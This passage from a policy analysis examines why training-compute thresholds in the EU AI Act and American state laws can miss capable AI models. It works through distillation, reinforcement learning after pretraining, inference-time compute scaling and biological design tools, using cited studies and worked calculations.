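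Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their proposals would burden few developers because, at the time, fewer than 20 organizations had trained models above 10²⁵ operations, and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴. But these figures count organizations able to pay for large training runs, and distillation lets a developer build a student without one. They concede in a footnote that a team of six built Orca and that the number of developers using these techniques could grow significantly.

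Inherited status would also have to apply only to deliberate distillation. Otherwise, nearly every new language model would count as a student, because the web is full of text written by flagged models and new models learn from it.

Existing EU rules are much more lenient towards people who modify a flagged model. As DLA Piper explains, a company that modifies someone else's model is generally presumed to have made a significant change, and so to have become a provider itself, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented teacher, a third is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to fine-tune the teacher itself and probably have no new duties, but if it used the same amount to train a much weaker student, inherited status would require it to assess the student for systemic risk. This would seem perverse to the company, though there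 is some justification for it, since the teacher's provider has already had to assess the teacher, while the student may never have been assessed.

A minimum size could protect hobbyists and small firms, but a workable one is hard to find. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $1,400 at the 2024 price. Any minimum low enough to include that student would also include many hobby projects.

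The revenue test in the state laws already protects small companies, so if those states adopted inherited status, a small company with a distilled model would have few duties. But nobody would have to test the student for dangerous abilities. In the EU, inherited status would bring the full set of duties, so the Commission would need a quick way to exempt weak students, such as a short set of benchmarks on which the provider compares the student with its teacher.

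## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while adding too few operations to push its total past a threshold. The EU and the American states both count these operations, and all of them are in the model's own total, unlike in distillation, where some of the operations behind a model's abilities are in another model's total.

### Learning from graded attempts

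Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution, as long as the grader can recognize a correct one.

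DeepSeek's method for training R1 compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right and score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, it would have got +3.87, because the method rewards rare successes more. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already be able to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

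### Where the operations go

Since writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, the total for a developer who trains once on every attempt is

C ≈ 8 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters in use and T the number of tokens in all the attempts. Sampling, the writing of attempts, then accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, sampling accounts for more than half. The usual formula, with its factor of 6, leaves sampling out altogether.

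The EU's general rule probably covers the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, since those attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues likewise recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. The state laws mention reinforcement learning but do not specify whether it includes generating the attempts.

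In DeepSeek's experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model made over 5 million attempts. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, sampling took about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the updates took about 7.9 × 10²¹. The total is five times the compute used to distill the same base model, but only 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain it.

During reinforcement learning, a model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. A developer who uses the hardware-based formula to estimate compute from chip-hours therefore has to assume a lower utilisation than in pretraining, or the estimate will be too high.

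Grading can take almost no compute, such as when a program compares two numbers, or it can require a separate reward model. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train such graders. Developers also use models to build the practice tasks. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was trained in environments that were generated entirely this way, including the tools, tasks and grading rubrics.

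### Large gains from small additions

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The figure covers about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out the pretraining of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rent.

About 101,000 of the chip-hours went into R1-Zero, a first version that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI estimates that this training took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Measured by DeepSeek's chip-hours, the share is less than 4%, and the share of operations would be even lower if the chips were less busy than in pretraining. Even on the higher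 estimate, the total for pretraining and reinforcement learning is only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. The gap was narrower in graduate-level science, at 71.5% against 59.1%. Science answers are harder to check automatically, and reinforcement learning can do little for a model that doesn't know the relevant facts.

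OpenAI's o1 improved in science as well. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH benchmark problems. The extra training was small, but some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question.

### Similar loss, different ability

The comparison in Kaplan's December 2026 post covers general ability rather than a few benchmarks. It sets pretraining loss against Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from it:

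| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. But o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and o3 scored 22 more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

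Pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so later training could not have lowered it. The comparison therefore shows how far apart models can end up when their pretraining was about equally good. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

The comparison does not include compute figures. If o3's reinforcement learning had taken as many operations as its pretraining, a cumulative count would have shown the difference between o3 and GPT-4o even though the loss did not. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against judging a model by its pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against the EU and state laws, which count both stages.

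Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the 2024 price of about $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On that estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be above the EU's threshold but below the state threshold. Its 10-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not change either result.

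### Reasons to expect the gap to shrink

Reinforcement learning may not remain a small share of training compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and expected it to make up the majority of training compute before long. At that rate, a developer that used a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would use about the same amount for each a few months later. Growth that fast has to stop once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, but by then it would account for a large part of the total counted toward a legal threshold.

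The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers indirect evidence of the effects of scaling up reinforcement learning. In a late-2026 post in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, they point out that OpenAI's best capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. They suspect that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nostalgebraist argues that agents in 2024 were too weak to explain the earlier one at OpenAI. If so, the largest gains came with large amounts of compute, which a cumulative count would include.

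More compute would also make the compute count more informative if each operation achieved less. Reinforcement learning appears to use data inefficiently. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt contains thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining corrects the model's prediction at every token. The 5 million grades in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment contain at most about 640 kilobytes of information, which seems too little to teach a model much mathematics from scratch.

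Perhaps the model learned most of the mathematics in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other methods of building AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies that reached a similar view of fine-tuning, one of which found that it rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Both studies predate the large reasoning models, so they don't settle whether the same is true of reinforcement learning.

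"Harnessing" could explain a large rise in scores. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning could raise its first-attempt score from 10% to 80% without enabling it to solve anything it couldn't already solve with repeated attempts.

Even if reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, it can make the model much more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. A user who can't tell a correct laboratory protocol from a wrong one gets little from a model that is right one time in ten, and much more from one that is right eight times in ten. But pretraining would then limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, which would help regulators, because a model with very little pretraining could not become dangerous through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's results with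 a 32-billion-parameter model fit this view, since the version trained with reinforcement learning performed much worse than the version that learned from R1.

Pretraining progress has also sped up again, with OpenAI's loss falling faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the new rate at about 0.156 a year, up from 0.022, based on 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Recent progress therefore can't be due to reinforcement learning alone. Training compute would reveal this pretraining progress only to the extent that it came from larger runs rather than better methods.

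### When a cumulative count catches the model

Counting reinforcement learning changes the result only for models whose pretraining falls a little short of the threshold. If the developer spends r times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the smallest pretraining run that ends up above the threshold is

B = threshold / (1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Smallest pretraining run flagged in the EU | Smallest pretraining run flagged in the states |
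|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 300% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have had to use twice that amount for reinforcement learning to bring R1 above the EU's threshold.

If R1 deserved scrutiny when it appeared, it is therefore a structural miss for training-compute thresholds. A model that used all of R1's training compute for pretraining would have been DeepSeek-V3 with at most a fifth more pretraining, and it would have been far weaker than R1 at mathematics.

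The same reinforcement learning would not cause a miss if the base model were already above the threshold, because the developer would have to assess the model anyway. If developers come to use several times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting both would flag many models that counting pretraining alone would not. Structural misses of this kind are therefore most likely among efficient, mid-sized models and among models whose developers add reinforcement learning to someone else's base model.

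### Developers who modify another company's model

In the EU, when a developer keeps training its own model after release, the added compute counts toward that model's total. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. Other companies that modify the model, which the guidelines call downstream modifiers, normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

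The European Commission set this threshold because it expected that such a large modification would significantly change the model, and that the original provider could not have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one in the same way. A relative threshold would treat models equally if they had all trained on the same amount of data. But a model trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size has ten times the training compute, so a modifier could do ten times as much reinforcement learning on it before becoming a provider.

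A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a fixed figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. Oddly, whether a modifier becomes a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer discloses. Suppose an outside company had turned DeepSeek-V3's base into R1-Zero. A third of the base's compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than even Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero's training, so the company would not have become a provider. If DeepSeek had kept the model's size and training data secret, the lower fixed figure would have applied, and the company probably would have become one.

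Some models can exceed the EU's threshold without anyone having to report them. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. The first company's own model is still below the threshold. The second company is presumed not to be a provider, because its modification used only 31% of the original compute.

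The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. Anyone who exceeds that share when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, and the new model is presumed to carry systemic risk too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar cutoff. It would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the bill's 10²⁶ threshold.

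### Where the 15% comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for a different purpose. They wanted the United States to count fine-tuning toward the Biden order's 10²⁶ threshold only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, either at once or over several rounds. The exemption would spare developers who fine-tune a model lightly to make it safer or adapt it to a task.

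They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model, and took their data from a 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla paper. The loss there varied by about 1% for no systematic reason, so they required a fall of 2% to be 95% sure of a real improvement. They assumed that loss falls with compute as

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

where L is loss and C is training compute. For loss to fall to 98% of its original value, compute must rise by a factor of

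0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

This derivation has a flaw even for ordinary pretraining. In the Chinchilla paper's formula, the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss above about 1.69, a floor that no amount of training can lower. The formula gives the paper's main model a loss of about 1.94, so training can reduce only about 0.25 of it. Cutting the whole loss by 2% means cutting that reducible part by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the compute, not 14.4% more. By this calculation, a modification could exceed the EU's one-third cutoff and still not produce a detectable improvement.

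With reinforcement learning, the error is in the opposite direction, because a model can become much more capable with no fall in pretraining loss. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some fine-tuning that uses little compute has large effects. They cite UL2R, a method that can greatly improve performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. The cases below show how both cutoffs would have worked if an outside company had made each change.

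| Change to the base model | Extra compute as a share of pretraining | Over 15%? | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.06% | no | no |
| UL2R | 0.1–1% | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model | about 0.3% | no | no |
| GPT-4o to o1 | under 10% | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3's base to R1-Zero | under 4% or about 20%, depending on the estimate | only on the higher estimate | no |

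The 15% rule would be weaker than the EU's existing method if it were applied to a developer's own model. If a company pretrained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then used another 10% for reinforcement learning, a full cumulative count would put the model above the EU's threshold. The 15% rule would ignore that 10% and leave the model unflagged.

The European Commission could cover a powerful modification that used little compute without changing its one-third cutoff. Under its guidelines, the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the cutoff is an "indicative criterion" for that. Raising a model's score on competition mathematics from 10% to 71% would seem to meet the test at any level of compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically"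 when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that read this would have little reason to test whether its modification had changed the model significantly.

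## Compute spent when the model is used

A model can give far better answers when a user lets it work longer on each question. This involves no training, whereas fine-tuning another firm's model involves at least some, which a regulator could count. The model's capability therefore depends on how much compute each user is willing to use, and no number fixed at the end of training can describe it.

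### Ways to buy a better answer

The simplest way to spend more compute when a model is used is to have it reason for longer, and many reasoning models have a setting for this. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size.

A user can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep one answer. To choose it, the user can run a program that tests each answer, take the most common answer, or have a second model score them.

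Search applies the same idea to the steps within a task. The model proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and explores the best ones further. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, used its neural network thousands of times in each search.

In a team of agents, several copies of a model divide a job, use tools such as a command line, and check one another's work. Even a single agent can do much more than the model alone. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that when a modest model becomes a powerful agent, the capability comes as much from the surrounding software as from the model.

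### One model, many scores

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, gives AlphaGo Zero's strength with and without search. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models attempt problems up to 10,000 times. The table also includes scores for OpenAI's o1, from an OpenAI chart discussed in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), and for OpenAI's o3, from the original version of Ord's essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

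| Model and task | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (Elo rating) | 3,055 without search | 5,185 with search |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% with 1 attempt | 29.6% with 5 attempts, 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% with 1 attempt | 7.1% with 10,000 attempts |
| o1, AIME (competition mathematics) | about 20% | about 80% with 100 times the compute |
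| o3, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 76% | 88% |

The best human Go players have ratings in the low 3,000s. The same network therefore plays like a professional without search, and about 2,000 points above any human when it uses search.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at AISI, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. Each model could submit up to 999 answers.

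| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

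The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On TerminalBench, AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times as large barely helped.

AISI also ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden code by exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

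### Why it helps when answers can be checked

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of independent attempts. With 250 attempts, it is 92%. If a program can test the answers, the user gets a correct one 92% of the time. If nobody can tell right from wrong and the user picks at random, the chance is still 1%. Voting may not help either. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 5% of the time, that answer will usually beat the right one, however many attempts there are.

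Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts, for 98.4%. When they used votes or reward models to choose a final answer, the same increase in attempts raised the score only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In programming and formal proofs, unit tests and proof checkers can find the correct attempt automatically.

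Checking answers can't help a model that never produces a correct one. In the same study, the eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar effect within a single long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because a model got credit for any correct answer it submitted, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

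This suggests that extra inference increases the danger of cyberattacks more than that of biological weapons. A model can often test hacking code within seconds and try again if it fails. Testing a protocol for growing a pathogen may take weeks in a laboratory. However, none of these studies directly compared the two, and some steps in biology can also be checked by computer.

### How much training compute it can replace

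In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson set out the early evidence on trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each technique could reduce one of the two by about an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) while increasing the other by somewhat more than an order of magnitude.

Experiments in 2024 supported this for problems the smaller model could sometimes solve. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) that on such problems a small model with extra inference could beat one 14 times larger using the same total number of operations. Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 at equal inference compute. The small model found correct answers to more problems on three mathematics benchmarks,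 but the large one almost always did better at competitive programming.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a more extreme result, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME. The small models used separate reward models, and the best test-time strategy depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on four reasoning datasets and also found that no strategy was always best. With the right strategy for each type of model, however, performance kept rising with the compute budget.

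Other work is less favorable to spending compute on inference. In *Scale or Reason?*, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained with a fifth of the compute matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model on general multiple-choice questions. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, concludes that extra inference compute is better than extra training compute when a good reward model is available and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

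Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public benchmark results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Token counts also overstate the difference in inference compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the model trained with less compute has a third as many parameters, each token takes a third of the operations, so it needs only about five times as much inference compute.

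In the same data, scores eventually leveled off, and models with more training compute did better at any given amount of inference compute. The analysis left out repeated sampling with selection, for which Brown and colleagues found continued gains over four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* also describes the tradeoff between training and inference compute as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

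The gains from inference also depend on the size of the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, extra reasoning raised the larger model's score about five times as fast. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more.

These results matter more for the American state laws than for the EU's. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, whose developers can buy extra inference too. If models trained with more compute still perform better at equal budgets, the ranking stays much the same. But with enough inference, a model below the states' threshold could become capable of the catastrophic harm their laws target, even if every larger model could do the same at lower cost.

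### Inference at deployment and during training

Ord separates inference at deployment, when people use a finished model, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's answers to build a better model. The training-compute count excludes only inference at deployment. Erben and colleagues support this exclusion because they consider inference by later users outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers.

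As an example, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The original essay gives a rule of thumb:

E = P + 0.7 × I

where E is the effective training compute, P the pretraining compute and I the extra inference, all in orders of magnitude. Here, E is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that such a large jump is possible, because scores leveled off in every period examined. Ord accepts that current techniques often reach a plateau, but observes that developers are pushing it back. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

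Inference during training can produce a model that needs no extra inference later. A developer improves a model's answers by letting it reason or search for longer, trains a new model to give those better answers directly, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, playing 29 million games against itself, and its final network played at a professional level even without search. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory do the same with language models, and warned that the process might stall after a few rounds.

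The EU's training-compute total includes inference during training. But Ord says the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company places a model on the market, and he worries that regulators may therefore learn too little about models that companies keep for internal use. Ansari, however, cites an analysis by Pistillo which finds that the AI Act also applies to systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions.

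To account for inference at deployment, Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them to use large inference budgets. This would probably cover gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but not gpt-oss-20b, which took 5.5 × 10²³, although both can reason at length. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would make the rules more complex and the boundary less clear.

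### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators start from the inference compute that is normal for a model with a given training total, convert any excess into equivalent training compute, and add it to that total. They estimate that, for most tasks, two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

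Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, for which they give a normal figure of about 10¹¹ operations per request. If a request uses 10¹⁴, the excess is three orders of magnitude, which by their ratio is worth two orders of training compute:

10²⁴ × 10² = 10²⁶ FLOP.

The regulator has to multiply the model's total of 10²⁴ operations by 100, because adding 10¹⁴ operations would change almost nothing. The new total of 10²⁶ is ten times the EU's threshold and exactly at the American one, which a model must exceed to be flagged.

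In their worked example, Pistillo and Villalobos raise the compute for a request from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ operations and call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Their total of 10²⁶ could still be right, because they expect most capabilities to level off after two or three orders of magnitude.

The unit is a bigger problem, because it takes this model roughly 10¹¹ operations to write one token, not to answer a request. With the standard compute-efficient ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. Taken literally, the rule would multiply the training total by about 100 for an everyday chatbot reply.

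Even with the right unit, the result would depend on the task and on whose estimate of the ratio the regulator used. The table below applies several estimates to a 10²⁴ FLOP model that uses 1,000 times its normal inference compute, assuming that each ratio holds over the whole range.

| Basis for the conversion | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 10²⁶ FLOP |
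| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and programming: 5–6 orders of inference replace 3–4 of training | 3 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Ord: 10 times the inference equals 3–10 times the pretraining | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Ruiloba Portilla: 1.4 orders of inference replace 1 of training | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| HealthBench results of McFadyen and colleagues: almost no gain | about 10²⁴ |

The regulator would also have to choose which request to convert. A typical request is a poor guide to the requests of someone who uses a thousand times more compute. But if the regulator used the largest worthwhile request, the ratio for most tasks would bring any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP over the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos say there are hundreds of such models and acknowledge that monitoring them would be difficult. For an open model, perhaps nobody knows how large the largest request is.

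In the Forethought essay, Ord identifies a more basic difficulty. A training threshold is meant to pick out dangerous models, but a threshold that includes inference at deployment also depends on how people use those models.

### Whether the cost limits the danger

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suspect that avoiding a threshold through heavy inference may not be worthwhile for a company with many customers. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Stealing a model's parameters also becomes less attractive if the thief still has to pay for heavy inference.

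This is reassuring about harms that require millions of copies of a model, but a single catastrophe may require only one success. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who needs high performance on just a few tasks. Inference scaling increases the number of models that can provide that performance.

A few tasks can be cheap even at very large budgets. AISI's largest budget was 100 million tokens, for an attack on a simulated network. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, the basic computation would take

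2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

about two millionths of the model's pretraining compute. At the 2024 price of training compute, that is about $5. Inference uses chips less efficiently, and long contexts add work, but even at 100 times that price the attempt would cost about $500. DeepSeek-V3 might fail at any budget, of course, but the cost alone would not stop an attacker from trying.

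The cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year according to Epoch AI. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The trend may slow, and benchmarks may exaggerate it because distilled models tend to do unusually well on them. Computing capacity for running agents is growing too, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year.

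A weaker model given several attempts can cost less than a stronger model given one. In Brown and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 with five attempts per issue. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### Which rules count inference

No compute threshold now in force counts inference at deployment. Ansari found no mention of inference in the thresholds of the EU AI Act or the Biden order, or in the UK's code of practice for frontier AI. The American state laws leave it out too, since answering a user's question neither trains nor modifies a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but its thresholds also cover only training.

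In the EU, inference compute matters after a model has been flagged. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, requires developers of the most advanced models to account for it, according to Ord. This may lead to better tests of flagged models, but it doesn't help the Commission find models below the threshold.

Choosing a budget for those tests is also hard. AISI limits some of its cybersecurity tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they start to fail.

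Regulators could instead monitor or restrict inference, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify heavy users. Ansari assessed 20 such measures and found that for 15 of them, some of the necessary technology is already in commercial use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. Measures that rely on cloud companies are also much less effective when people run open models on their own computers.

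## Specialised biological design tools

A biological design tool may be dangerous even if it was trained with little compute. These tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological objects. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call them "narrow but highly capable". Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but someone could use the same abilities to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

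Compute thresholds can miss biological design tools because these tools take much less compute to train than a frontier chatbot, and because the laws now in force apply their thresholds only to models with broad abilities.

### What the tools learn and produce

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure-prediction models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. Protein-design models do the reverse, proposing a sequence that should produce a shape or function the user specifies.

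ESM3, made by the American company EvolutionaryScale, can do both. It learned by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can supply whatever they know about a desired protein and let the model complete the rest.

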